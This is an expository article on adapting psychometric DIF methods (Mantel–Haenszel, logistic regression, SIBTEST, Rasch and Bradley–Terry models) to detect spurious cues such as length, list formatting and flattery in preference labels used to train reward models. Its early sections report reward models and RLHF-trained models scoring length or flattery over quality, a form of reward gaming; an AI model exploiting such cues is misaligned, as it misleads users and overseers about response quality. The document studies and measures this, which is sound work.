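# Differential item functioning methods for finding spurious cues in preference data

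## Biased test questions and misleading preference labels

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from different groups, matched on whatever the test measures, have different chances of giving a particular answer. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, developed methods for detecting DIF to check whether exam questions were fair to examinees of different sexes, ethnic groups and first languages. Developers of AI language models have a similar problem. They train their models partly on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, but people sometimes judge a response by its length, layout or flattering tone instead of its quality.

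### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one somebody preferred. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture by Lambert from a course on training language models, describes several ways developers collect these pairs. Paid annotators read a conversation and compare two continuations, following pages of instructions. Chatbot users see two answers next to each other and click on one. Visitors to public comparison sites can also declare a tie. The scales also differ. For its early Claude models, Anthropic used eight points with no neutral middle, so annotators had to favour one response. Whatever the scale, almost everyone then reduces the judgement to a binary label, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected".

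Some preference labels do not come from annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets with very different origins. People labelled the first, a set of 19,600 comparisons of long answers to questions. The second took its labels from upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites. For the third, a language model wrote one answer under a prompt for a good answer and another under a prompt for a bad one, and the prompts determined the label.

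A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs to give any response a score, such that the scores predict which response people prefer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses i and j have scores r_i and r_j, then

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The log-odds that i wins equal the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then score a language model's responses with the reward model and train the language model to write responses that score well.

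The reasons behind a label play no part in this procedure. Suppose longer responses get the "chosen" label somewhat more often than shorter ones. A reward model that adds a little to the score of every long response will then fit the labels better than one that doesn't, and the fit is equally good whether the extra words were useful or merely looked thorough. A measurable feature of a response, such as its length, its use of lists or a flattering tone, is a cue. A spurious cue is one that affects the label but is no part of the quality that the label should record. A small extension of the formula keeps the two influences apart:

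P(i beats j) = σ(q_i − q_j + β(c_i − c_j)).

Here q is quality, c is the cue, and the cue coefficient β is the change in the log-odds of winning per unit of difference in the cue, with quality held fixed. If annotators follow this model, the score that best predicts their labels is q + βc. An ordinary reward model will therefore tend to learn this sum, including the annotators' bias.

Singhal and colleagues tested how much a single cue can account for by replacing the learned reward model with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target length. They used it to train language models with seven billion parameters. On the question-answering data, the resulting model beat its starting point in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. On the machine-written data, the figures were 64% and 63%. These results suggest that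 the learned reward models contributed little beyond what a reward for length could provide. They leave open whether length was a spurious cue, because a longer answer can be more informative and, as Singhal and colleagues point out, the simulated judges may themselves have favored length.

Reward models can also rely on a cue more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses so that each pair differed mainly in one of five cues: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On these pairs, the cues on average correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but clearly positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). The problem persists after several years of attempts to fix it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) still describes spurious correlations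 as common in reward models, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) begins its survey of earlier work with the problem of rewarding attributes that predict labels but don't track quality.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted choices in 2,500 pairs from their reward models' training data. Where one response had list formatting and the other had none, annotators had chosen the formatted one 65.5% of the time. Some or all of the excess over 50% may reflect better answers rather than a bias towards lists. The formatted responses may have come from stronger models, or answered questions that suit a list. Test developers have dealt with the same ambiguity for decades, and much of their vocabulary is meant to distinguish bias from real differences.

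### Impact, DIF and bias

The construct is the attribute that a test's makers want to measure, such as skill in mathematics. Scores never depend on the construct alone. A mathematics question set in a long story about baseball also tests reading speed and knowledge of baseball, and the score differences that result are called construct-irrelevant variance. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026), a standard handbook of the field, treats fairness largely as a matter of keeping this variance out. It describes a fair test as one that gives as much information as possible about the construct, whatever the examinee's irrelevant characteristics. For preference labels, the construct is the quality of a response as the annotators' instructions define it, and a spurious cue is a source of construct-irrelevant variance.

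Suppose that 62% of boys and 48% of girls answer a mathematics question correctly, an example from Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*. The gap has at least two possible explanations. The boys in the sample may know more of the mathematics being tested, in which case the item has measured a real difference. Or the item may depend partly on something unrelated to mathematics that helps boys.

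Psychometricians call the first of these impact. *Is Difference in Measurement Outcome between Groups Differential Responding, Bias or Disparity?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) traces two uses of the word. Some writers used it for the raw gap in correct answers, whatever its cause. In 1992, Terry Ackerman restricted it to a gap caused by a real difference in a valid skill. The restricted sense is the useful one for preference data, where the raw gap is already called the win rate.

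DIF is the part of the gap that remains after matching. The analyst compares boys and girls of equal mathematical ability, usually judged by their total test score, and checks whether their chances of answering the one question correctly still differ. The group that may be treated unfairly is called the focal group, and the other is the reference group. Dorans and Holland (1992) describe the principle in *DIF Detection and Description* as the need to "compare the comparable".

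Matching pupils by total score can change which questions appear biased. Briggs analyses a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 girls and 745 boys. Boys did better on question 8 by 7.6 percentage points, one of the larger gaps on the test, but the difference was small and not statistically significant among pupils with similar total scores. Girls did better on question 12 by only 3.1 points, but it showed moderate DIF. Boys did slightly better on the test as a whole, so even a small lead for girls on one question went against the overall pattern. Screening by raw gaps would have removed question 8 instead of question 12.

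DIF is uniform when one group's advantage, measured in log-odds, is the same at every level of the construct. A constant shift in log-odds changes the percentages less near 0% and 100%. DIF is non-uniform when the advantage changes in size or direction with the level. In an artificial example that Briggs plots, success on a question depends strongly on ability in the reference group and only weakly in the focal group. One unit below average ability, 35% of the focal group answer correctly, compared with 18% of the reference group. One unit above average, the figures are 65% and 82%. Averaging over all levels could hide these differences. In preference data, non-uniform DIF would mean that a cue affects only some comparisons. For example, annotators might rely on length when both responses are poor and ignore it when both are good.

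Deciding that a question is biased takes a further judgement after DIF is found. A question may show DIF because it draws on a second skill that is part of the construct the test is meant to measure. If one group has had more geometry lessons, its members will do better on the geometry questions than their total scores predict, but few people would remove geometry from a mathematics test for that reason. Wu and colleagues quote the usual view from their co-author Bruno Zumbo, that DIF is necessary but not sufficient for bias. Analysts first establish that there is DIF and that it is big enough to matter, and then experts read the question and try to explain it, though sometimes they can't find a reason.

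Wu and colleagues disagree with the half of the doctrine that says a biased question must show DIF. Two groups of equal ability may still differ in other ways, such as motivation, and they worry that a comparison that ignores those differences can miss an effect or attribute it to the wrong cause. The same caution applies to preference data. A statistic can show that length affects labels when measured quality is equal, but the claim that length is no part of quality needs a separate argument.

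### Where the methods came from

*The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing* (Geisinger) dates systematic work on test fairness to the early 1960s. For a long time, researchers called the study of single questions "item bias" research. The dispute that best shows why matching matters began when the Golden Rule Insurance Company and several Black individuals sued the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the largest American test maker, over the Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents. They settled after eight years, on terms reported in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984). ETS would sort the exam's questions into two classes and build new tests from the preferred class as far as supplies allowed. A question belonged to that class if at least 40% of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates answered it correctly,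 and if the rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 15 percentage points.

That rule is about raw gaps. The general counsel of ETS objected that to infer bias from different results was "an unwarranted inferential leap". Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who had helped to shape the settlement, replied that between two questions of the same content and difficulty there was no good reason to use the one with the larger gap. His argument is reasonable as advice on choosing questions, but it gives no way to tell a biased question from a fair one because it ignores the candidates' ability. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) tested the procedure on items from the Scholastic Aptitude Test and found it ineffective at detecting biased items and a possible threat to the test's reliability and validity. The damage might arise because, if two groups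 differ in what they know, the questions that best separate people who know the subject from people who don't will tend to show the widest gaps, and the rule discards those first. By contrast, *Ten Years of Progress Toward Assessment Reform*, from the campaign group FairTest, credits the settlement with making the exam fairer without making it easier.

In the method that became standard at ETS, the analyst matches examinees by dividing them into levels by test score, then compares the two groups within each level and pools the comparisons into one figure. Holland and Thayer (1986) applied this existing technique for contingency tables to exam questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, and their 1988 chapter, *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, brought it to more readers.

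### The same problem in preference labels

Suppose that each of 1,000 preference pairs has a longer and a shorter response, and that the longer one is better in 600 of them. Suppose also that annotators pick the better response 80% of the time, whatever its length. The longer response then wins 480 of the 600 pairs in which it is better and 80 of the 400 in which it is worse, or 56% overall. The excess over 50% is entirely impact, meaning that longer responses win more often because they are more often better, and not because length influences the annotators.

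Suppose instead that annotators pick the better response 85% of the time when it is the longer one and only 70% of the time when it is the shorter one. The longer response then wins 510 of the 600 pairs and 120 of the 400, or 63% overall. Some of the 13 points above one half are still impact, but some are DIF, because length now changes the label even when quality is held fixed. If the gap in quality is the same size in all pairs, the formula with the cue coefficient gives the two shares. With c set to 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter, β is about 0.44, enough for the longer of two equally good responses to win 61% of the time. If β were zero, the longer response would win about 56% of all pairs, so roughly 6 of the 13 points reflect quality and 7 reflect length.

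That division was possible only because the example stipulated which response was better. Other stipulations lead to the same win rates:

| Pairs in which the longer response is better | Annotators pick it when the better one is longer | Annotators pick it when the better one is shorter | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 86% | 74% | 56% |
| 60% | 85% | 70% | 63% |
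| 72% | 80% | 80% | 63% |

A win rate of 56% can be entirely impact or entirely DIF, and a win rate of 63% can arise even when length has no effect. The 65.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues counted for list formatting is the same kind of figure, so it doesn't show on its own how much annotators were rewarding the lists and how much they were rewarding better answers.

Examinees can be matched by ability because each one answers many other questions, and the total score is a rough measure of ability. A preference pair often has only a single label, from an annotator whose judgement is itself in doubt. Can methods that depend on matching still find the cues that sway preference labels, and measure how strongly, when there is no comparable score for response quality?

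## The main statistics for detecting item bias

The main DIF procedures date from the 1980s and early 1990s. In *A Review of Recent Developments in Differential Item Functioning*, Mapuranga, Dorans and Middleton (2008) noted that many practical settings still relied on essentially the same methods as in the late 1980s. These methods all use right and wrong answers, each examinee's group, and some measure of ability. They differ mainly in how they use the ability measure.

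Suppose that 600 people take a mathematics test, half from the reference group and half from the focal group. Their total scores put 100 members of each group in a low band, 100 in a middle band and 100 in a high band. On a question about fractions, they do as follows:

| Score band | Reference group right | Focal group right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.56 |
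| Middle | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.50 |
| High | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1.71 |

The two groups have the same distribution of scores, so impact can't explain the gap, to the extent that the scores measure ability well. Real analyses usually have many more than three score levels, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Mantel–Haenszel

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure compares odds. In the low band, the reference group's odds of a right answer are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the focal group's are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio of 1.56 in the table. The procedure assumes that the true odds ratio is the same in every band and estimates this common value by

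α = Σ(R_r × W_f / N) ÷ Σ(W_r × R_f / N).

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers, r and f stand for the reference and focal groups, N is the number of people in the band, and the sums run over the bands. The result is a weighted average of the odds ratios in the separate bands. Here N is 200 throughout and cancels out:

α = (40×70 + 60×50 + 80×30) / (60×30 + 40×50 + 20×70) = 8200/5200 = 1.58.

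An α of 1 means no DIF. To check whether 1.58 could be chance, the analyst asks how many right answers the reference group would have if the right answers in each band fell equally on both groups. The bands have 70, 110 and 150 right answers in total, so the reference group's half would be 35, 55 and 75, or 165 altogether. It actually has 180, an excess of 15. The Mantel–Haenszel chi-square is

χ² = (|excess| − 0.5)² / V = 14.5² / 33.3 = 6.32.

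The 0.5 corrects for approximating a count with a smooth curve. V is the variance that the reference group's count would have by chance. It is the sum over the bands of n_r n_f R W / (N²(N − 1)), where n_r and n_f are the group sizes in each band and R and W now count both groups together. With no DIF, χ² exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the result is statistically significant.

Significance depends on sample size as well as on the size of the effect, so ETS also converts α to the scale on which it measures the difficulty of questions:

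D = −2.35 ln α.

For the fractions question D = −1.07, and the minus sign means the question is harder for the focal group. ETS then sorts questions into three categories. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* sets out the rules in log-odds, with boundaries at 0.43 and 0.64, or 1 and 1.5 on the D scale. Category B, slight to moderate DIF, requires an absolute D of at least 1 that differs significantly from zero. Category C, moderate to large DIF, requires an absolute D of at least 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1. All other questions are in category A, negligible DIF. For an examinee with a 50% chance of answering correctly, DIF at the two boundaries would change that chance by about 11 and 15 percentage points.

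The fractions question belongs in category B, but this classification is uncertain because the standard error of ln α is about 0.175, which gives a 95% confidence interval for D from roughly −1.9 to −0.3. The double requirement for category C is also hard to meet. With samples of this size, a question whose true D was exactly 1.5 would qualify only about one time in five. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the category C rule often has low detection rates even when samples are large.

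Like ln α, the cue coefficient β is a difference in log-odds. In the earlier invented example of annotators who leaned towards longer responses, β was 0.44. This is equivalent to an absolute D of 1.03, just large enough for category B. However, ETS set these boundaries for exam questions, and a reward model trained on a very large set of labels could learn a bias well below them.

### When the advantage changes direction

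The assumption of a common odds ratio fails badly on some questions. Suppose the same 600 people answer a question about reading a graph:

| Score band | Reference group right | Focal group right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.46 |
| Middle | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| High | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 2.15 |

Weak examinees do better on the question if they belong to the focal group, and strong examinees do better if they belong to the reference group. Both sums in the formula for α equal 6600/200, so α is exactly 1, D is zero and the question falls in category A. Yet the share of correct answers differs between the groups by 15 percentage points in two of the three score bands.

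Researchers have found the same weakness in simulations, where they know which questions have DIF because they put it there. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (Rogers and Swaminathan, 1993) found logistic regression more powerful than Mantel–Haenszel for non-uniform DIF and equally powerful for uniform DIF. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* (1996) covered 384 combinations of sample size, ability gap, effect size and other conditions. Mantel–Haenszel was not very effective on questions where the advantage reversed, while logistic regression and SIBTEST did about equally well under most conditions.

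An analyst who wants to keep the contingency tables can add a Breslow–Day test, which checks whether the odds ratios differ between bands. On the graph question, the test gives a chi-square of about 11.3, well above the 5% critical value of 5.99 for three bands.

### Standardization

The standardization method uses the same bands but compares proportions instead of odds. Its index is

P-DIF = Σ w(P_f − P_r) / Σ w,

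where P_f and P_r are the proportions of each group who answer correctly in a band, and w is the band's weight. The usual weight is the number of focal-group members in the band. The index then has a simple meaning: how much better or worse the focal group did than reference-group members with the same scores would have done in its place.

For the fractions question, each band shows a gap of 10 percentage points, so P-DIF is −0.10. That is the default threshold for flagging in difR, a package for the statistical language R, whose manual is *Collection of Methods to Detect Dichotomous Differential Item Functioning (DIF)* (Magis, Beland and Raiche, 2020). The flag depends only on the size of the index, so −0.10 is treated the same with 50 examinees as with 50,000.

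An odds ratio of 1.58 separates 50% from 61%, but it separates 95% from only about 97%, so a very easy question can have a sizeable D and a tiny P-DIF. The choice between them depends on the purpose, since P-DIF better reflects how many marks a group loses and D better reflects the strength of the underlying influence. Dorans and Holland report that ETS has used both methods, with Mantel–Haenszel to detect DIF and standardization to describe it.

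The graph question has a P-DIF of zero because the gaps of +15 and −15 points cancel out. Whether they cancel depends on how the focal group is spread across the score bands. If 150 of its members had scored in the low band and 50 in the high band, and the proportion answering correctly within each band had stayed the same, P-DIF would have been +0.05. Here, the gaps in the individual bands are more informative than any average of them.

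### Logistic regression

Logistic regression replaces the separate bands with an equation. Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed it for DIF in 1990. The analyst fits three models for the log-odds of a right answer, each of which adds one term to the last. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, writes them in this form, with τ here for the coefficients:

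- M0: τ₀ + τ₁T
- M1: τ₀ + τ₁T + τ₂G
- M2: τ₀ + τ₁T + τ₂G + τ₃TG

T is the test score and G is the group, say 0 for reference and 1 for focal. M0 uses only the score. M1 allows a constant gap in log-odds between the groups, so a better fit than M0 is evidence of uniform DIF. M2 adds the interaction TG, which lets the effect of the score differ between groups, so a better fit than M1 is evidence of non-uniform DIF.

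The likelihood-ratio test measures each improvement as twice the increase in the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed answers. For one added term, the 5% critical value is again 3.84. With the three bands coded −1, 0 and 1, the results for the two example questions are:

| Question | M0 to M1 (uniform DIF) | M1 to M2 (non-uniform DIF) |
|---|---|---|
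| Fractions | 6.81 | less than 0.1 |
| Graph | 0 | 11.39 |

On the fractions question, τ₂ is −0.455, which equals −ln α to three decimals. On the graph question, the log-odds of a right answer rise by 1.39 per band in the reference group and by 0.62 in the focal group. The interaction term captures this difference even though the groups do equally well on average.

Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression agree on the fractions question because Mantel–Haenszel is close to a special case of logistic regression, one with a separate intercept for each score band and no interaction between group and score. Paek recounts a 1979 proof of this by Nicholas Day and David Byar. They tested the group term in that model with a score test, which requires fitting only the model without DIF. The resulting statistic is the Mantel–Haenszel chi-square except for the 0.5 correction and a slight difference in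 the variance. For the fractions question, the score test gives 6.79, and Mantel–Haenszel without the correction gives 6.76.

Swaminathan and Rogers originally compared M0 with M2 to catch either kind of DIF in one test. This loses some statistical power, because the test has to allow for two new terms even when only one matters. Paek simulated 41-question tests with 100 to 500 people per group and found that separate tests for uniform and non-uniform DIF did consistently but only slightly better than the combined test. The likelihood-ratio and score tests also did consistently better than the Wald test, which Swaminathan and Rogers had used and which divides an estimated coefficient by its standard error.

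With a large enough sample, any of these tests will flag a trivial difference. Gesicki, in *Decision rules based on hypothesis tests and effect sizes*, traces this problem to the method's origins as purely a significance test, which led analysts to flag too many questions. Many analysts now also require a minimum effect size, commonly measured by ΔR², the increase in R² from the smaller model to the larger one. R² here measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much better a model fits than one that ignores both score and group. Bruno Zumbo and Roland Thomas treat a ΔR² below 0.13 as negligible and one above 0.26 as large. Michael Jodoin and Mark Gierl put the boundaries at 0.035 and 0.07. The difR package reports the classification under both sets of thresholds.

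These scales can differ sharply from the ETS categories. From M0 to M2, ΔR² is about 0.014 for the fractions question and 0.022 for the graph question. Both are negligible on either scale, although the fractions question is in category B and the graph question has 15-point gaps. ΔR² is small because knowing a person's group does little to predict whether they will answer correctly, even when group membership shifts the odds for the whole group. The shift in log-odds seems more useful for a cue that affects thousands of preference labels in the same direction.

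Another practical advantage of regression is that G can be a continuous variable instead of a group. Magis and colleagues' package supports this, so an analyst could test whether a question gets harder with age without dividing people into young and old. Length and many other cues are continuous too. The package also accepts a matching variable from outside the test in place of the total score, although the quality of the result then depends on that variable.

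### SIBTEST

Robin Shealy and William Stout published SIBTEST (simultaneous item bias test) in 1993. It again uses differences in proportions at each score level, but corrects for errors in the matching score. The analyst first divides the test into the suspect question and a matching set of questions believed to be free of DIF, then uses scores on the matching set to decide which test-takers to compare.

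The correction is needed when the groups differ in average ability, because members of different groups with the same score then differ in expected ability. Suppose the reference group averages 24 points on the matching set and the focal group averages 18, and that 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences in ability (this share is called the reliability of the score). A reference-group member who scores 20 is below that group's average and was probably a little unlucky. The best estimate of this person's average score over many such tests is 24 + 0.8 × (20 − 24) = 20.8. For a focal-group member who also scores 20, the estimate is 18 + 0.8 × (20 − 18) = 19.6.

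SIBTEST estimates how steeply success on the suspected question rises with ability in each group, and uses these slopes to adjust both proportions to a common point, here 20.2. The index is the weighted average of the adjusted differences:

B = Σ w(P*_r − P*_f) / Σ w,

where the asterisks mark adjusted proportions. The analyst divides B by its standard error to test it. If the two groups have the same average and the same reliability, as they could in the fractions example, the correction disappears and B is simply 0.10. The mirt package's documentation for *SIBTEST* accordingly describes the method as similar to Mantel–Haenszel with a regression correction. DeMars (2009), in *Modification of the Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression DIF procedures*, carried the correction over to those two methods to reduce false alarms.

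Positive and negative differences can cancel in B, as in P-DIF. A later version, Crossing-SIBTEST, finds the score where the advantage changes direction and reverses the sign of the differences on one side of it. For the graph question, the two 15-point gaps would then add up, and the index would be 0.10 instead of zero.

SIBTEST uses the concept of ability from item response theory, but Chang, Mazzeo and Roussos (1995) point out in *Detecting DIF for Polytomously Scored Items* that the method doesn't require the analyst to estimate a curve for each question. They extended SIBTEST to questions with more than two possible scores, such as essays with partial credit.

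### The Rasch and two-parameter models

Every method so far has used a score that the analyst can observe. Item response theory treats ability as an unobserved quantity, θ, and describes each question by a curve that gives the probability of a right answer at each level of θ. In the Rasch model, the simplest of these, a question has a single property, its difficulty b:

P(right) = σ(θ − b).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but compares a person with a question instead of comparing two responses.

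All Rasch curves are equally steep. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, a, which says how sharply a question separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it:

P(right) = σ(a(θ − b)).

For multiple-choice tests, analysts often add a third parameter, the minimum chance of a correct answer, to account for guessing. Paek simulated answers with that model, using minimums of up to 0.35.

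In this framework, a question has DIF if its curve differs between the two groups. If only the difficulties b_r and b_f differ, the gap in log-odds is a(b_f − b_r) at every level of ability, and the DIF is uniform. If the discriminations differ, the curves have different slopes and must cross, so the DIF is non-uniform.

The definition matches the Mantel–Haenszel one only under certain conditions. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) starts from Holland and Thayer's result that if the Rasch model holds and a question has the same curve in both groups, an appropriate matching score will also give a common odds ratio of 1. Once questions vary in discrimination or allow guessing, a question with identical curves in both groups can still show a difference between people with equal total scores.

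### Tests based on item response models

Frederic Lord's test compares the parameters directly. The analyst estimates the model separately in each group and, under the Rasch model, calculates

z = (b_f − b_r) / √(SE_f² + SE_r²),

where the SEs are the standard errors of the two difficulties. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Under the two-parameter model, Lord's test combines the differences in a and b into a chi-square:

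χ² = v′(S_r + S_f)⁻¹v, with v = (a_f − a_r, b_f − b_r).

S_r and S_f are 2×2 matrices of the sampling variances and covariances of the estimates in each group. For a test of two parameters, the critical value is 5.99. A large result can mean a difference in difficulty, discrimination or both.

Before comparing difficulties, the analyst must put the two groups on a common scale. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so separate estimates for two groups have no shared zero. Analysts create one by assuming that certain questions, the anchors, have no DIF. The choice of anchors can determine which other questions appear to have DIF. In *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, Zeileis (2025) analysed a mathematics exam that 729 students at the University of Innsbruck took in two back-to-back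 sessions. The 13 questions covered the same topics in both sessions, but some of the questions differed. With the first question as the anchor, almost every other question appeared to have DIF. With a question on linear equations as the anchor, only three did. Zeileis prefers the linear equations anchor because both sessions used the same template for that question, with different numbers.

The likelihood-ratio test fits one model to both groups twice. The analyst first requires every question to have the same parameters in both groups, then lets the parameters of the suspected question differ and keeps the rest as anchors. The statistic is twice the improvement in the log-likelihood, with one degree of freedom for each parameter set free. Magis and colleagues' version uses the Rasch model, and its formula neatly separates the two concepts that DIF analysis has to keep apart. For person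 i in group g answering question j, it amounts to

log-odds(right) = θ_i + γ_g − b_j + δ_gj.

The term γ_g is the average difference in ability between the groups. It applies to every question, so it is impact. δ_gj is the extra advantage or disadvantage on question j alone, which is DIF. The test checks whether δ_gj is zero. Because the Rasch model has no discrimination parameter, this version detects only uniform DIF.

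Analysts can also test all the questions together. Zeileis let every question's difficulty differ between the two exam sessions and obtained a statistic of 265, far above the critical value of 21. This is very strong evidence that some difficulties differed, but he needed the anchors and the separate tests to identify which ones.

Nambury Raju proposed measuring DIF by the area between the two groups' curves. The signed area is the integral of P_r(θ) − P_f(θ) over all values of θ, and the unsigned area is the integral of the absolute difference. If the curves are equally steep, both areas are equal in magnitude to the difference in difficulty. If the curves cross, the signed area can be close to zero while the unsigned area is large. With the three score bands treated as levels of ability, the curves fitted to the graph question have a signed area of zero and an unsigned area of about 1.24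 bands. To test an area for significance, the analyst divides it by its standard error.

Item response models make fuller use of the answers, but the analyst has to estimate more quantities and rely on the model's assumed shape. For uniform DIF, the extra work may not increase power. In simulations from Kondratek and Grudniewska's *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection* (2014), Mantel–Haenszel detected uniform DIF better than the likelihood-ratio test did. This fits a theoretical result from Holland and Thayer, cited by Paek, that no other unbiased test is more powerful than Mantel–Haenszel when the odds ratio is constant.

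| Method | Matches people on | Detects | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | Score levels | Uniform DIF | Common odds ratio α, D, categories A to C |
| Standardization | Score levels | Mainly uniform DIF | Average gap in the proportion right |
| Logistic regression | Score as a predictor | Uniform and non-uniform DIF | Log-odds coefficients, ΔR² |
| SIBTEST | Score levels, corrected for measurement error | Uniform DIF; the crossing version detects non-uniform DIF | Average adjusted gap in the proportion right |
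| Lord's test | Estimated ability, with anchors | Differences in difficulty, and in discrimination under the two-parameter model | Differences in parameters, z or chi-square |
| Likelihood-ratio test | Estimated ability, with anchors | Differences in whichever parameters the analyst sets free | Improvement in fit, differences in parameters |
| Raju's area | Estimated ability, with anchors | Uniform DIF with the signed area, either kind with the unsigned area | Area between the two curves |

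## Paired-comparison models and tests for group differences in them

A DIF test adds a term for group membership to a model of how people answer questions. Doing the same for preference labels requires a model of how people choose between two options. Louis Thurstone proposed one in 1927, for experiments on the senses. He assumed that each option makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, and that the judge picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at the time. If the strengths follow normal distributions, then

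P(i beats j) = Φ(μ_i − μ_j),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The scores μ_i and μ_j are the average strengths of the two impressions, in units of the standard deviation of the difference between them. The judge will sometimes pick the option with the lower average, and more often when the averages are close.

The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function σ instead of Φ. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of both models, Cattelan (2012) notes that Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 arrived at the Bradley–Terry formula independently. In practice the two models give similar answers. A gap that gives the stronger option a 75% chance of winning is 0.67 on Thurstone's scale and 1.10 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling the gap raises the chance to 91% in Thurstone's model and 90% in the Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry model is more convenient here because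 its scores are in log-odds, like the results of Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression.

Cattelan's running example is a survey of 303 business students in Vienna, who compared six European universities two at a time as places to spend a semester abroad. On Thurstone's scale, with the least popular university, Stockholm, set to zero, Paris scores 0.561 and London 0.982. The estimated chance that a student prefers London to Paris is therefore Φ(0.421), or 66%. The zero is arbitrary, as in the Rasch model, and a person who likes every option can make the same choices as someone who dislikes them all.

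### The Rasch model as a paired comparison

The Rasch model, P(right) = σ(θ − b), describes a contest between a person and a question, which the person wins by answering correctly. No contest pairs two people or two questions, but all the people and questions end up on one scale because they share opponents. Two chess clubs could similarly rank all their members on one list using only matches between the clubs.

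A DIF analysis adds a term to the log-odds of a right answer. If a question is unusually hard for the focal group, the log-odds are θ − b + δ for that group and θ − b for everyone else. A cue adds a term to the comparison of two responses, where the log-odds that response i is preferred to response j are q_i − q_j + β(c_i − c_j). In both cases, an observable attribute shifts the result away from what the two scores alone predict. The analyst can therefore use the same tests for both, which is the main reason DIF methods carry over to preference data.

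The Rasch model also contains a second paired comparison, between two questions. Suppose that somebody answers exactly one of questions j and k correctly. The odds that the correct one was j are

e^(θ − b_j) / e^(θ − b_k) = e^(b_k − b_j).

When a person answers exactly one of two questions correctly, the result can be treated as a vote that this question is easier. Both answers come from the same person, so ability cancels out and the votes follow a Bradley–Terry model. There is therefore no need to match these people by test score.

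DIF then appears as a disagreement between two groups of voters. Suppose 100 members of the reference group got exactly one of questions A and B right, and 60 of them got A right. In the focal group, only 40 of 100 such members got A right. The log-odds for A are 0.405 and −0.405, a difference of 0.81. Question A may be unfairly hard for the focal group, or B unfairly easy, or both. The analyst can't tell which from the votes alone, so again needs an anchor. In an example from *A different view on DIF* (2010), half of the pupils in one group would pass a test with one anchor, but about 10% would pass with another.

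### Adding cues

In 1973, Springall proposed a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which measured features fully determine each option's score. Other versions, which Cattelan also describes, give each option its own score and add the features on top. With one feature, this is the model with the cue coefficient β. Only the difference in the cue between the two responses matters, so if the cue is length, a pair of equally long responses gives no direct information about β, even if both are very long.

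The invented example of 1,000 preference pairs shows how to solve for β. The longer response won 85% of the time when it was the better one and 30% of the time when it was the worse one. Let g be the gap in quality, the same size in every pair, and let the cue difference be 1 in favour of the longer response. Converting the two win rates to log-odds gives two equations:

- ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735 = g + β
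- ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.847 = −g + β

Adding them gives 2β = 0.888, so β = 0.44. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2g = 2.582, so g = 1.29. The cue multiplies the longer response's odds of winning by e^0.444, or 1.56, while better quality multiplies the odds by 3.6. The first win rate comes from 600 pairs and the second from 400, so the standard error of β is about 0.08 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.60.

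Thurstone's model gives nearly the same result. Its cue coefficient is 0.26 on its own scale, so the longer of two equally good responses wins 60% of the time, compared with 61% in the Bradley–Terry model.

The assumption of equal quality gaps matters much more than the choice of curve. If longer responses were better by 1.735 when they were better, and worse by only 0.847 when they were worse, then β could be zero and the win rates would be exactly the same. β may therefore be impossible to estimate unless the analyst has information about quality from another source.

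An annotator's own characteristics enter the model differently. If older annotators liked every response more, their age would add the same amount to both scores in a pair and cancel out. Paired comparisons are useful partly for this reason, as they remove differences in generosity between judges. Age can make a difference only if it changes the weight that annotators give to some feature of the responses:

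P(i beats j) = σ(q_i − q_j + (β + δ_g)(c_i − c_j)).

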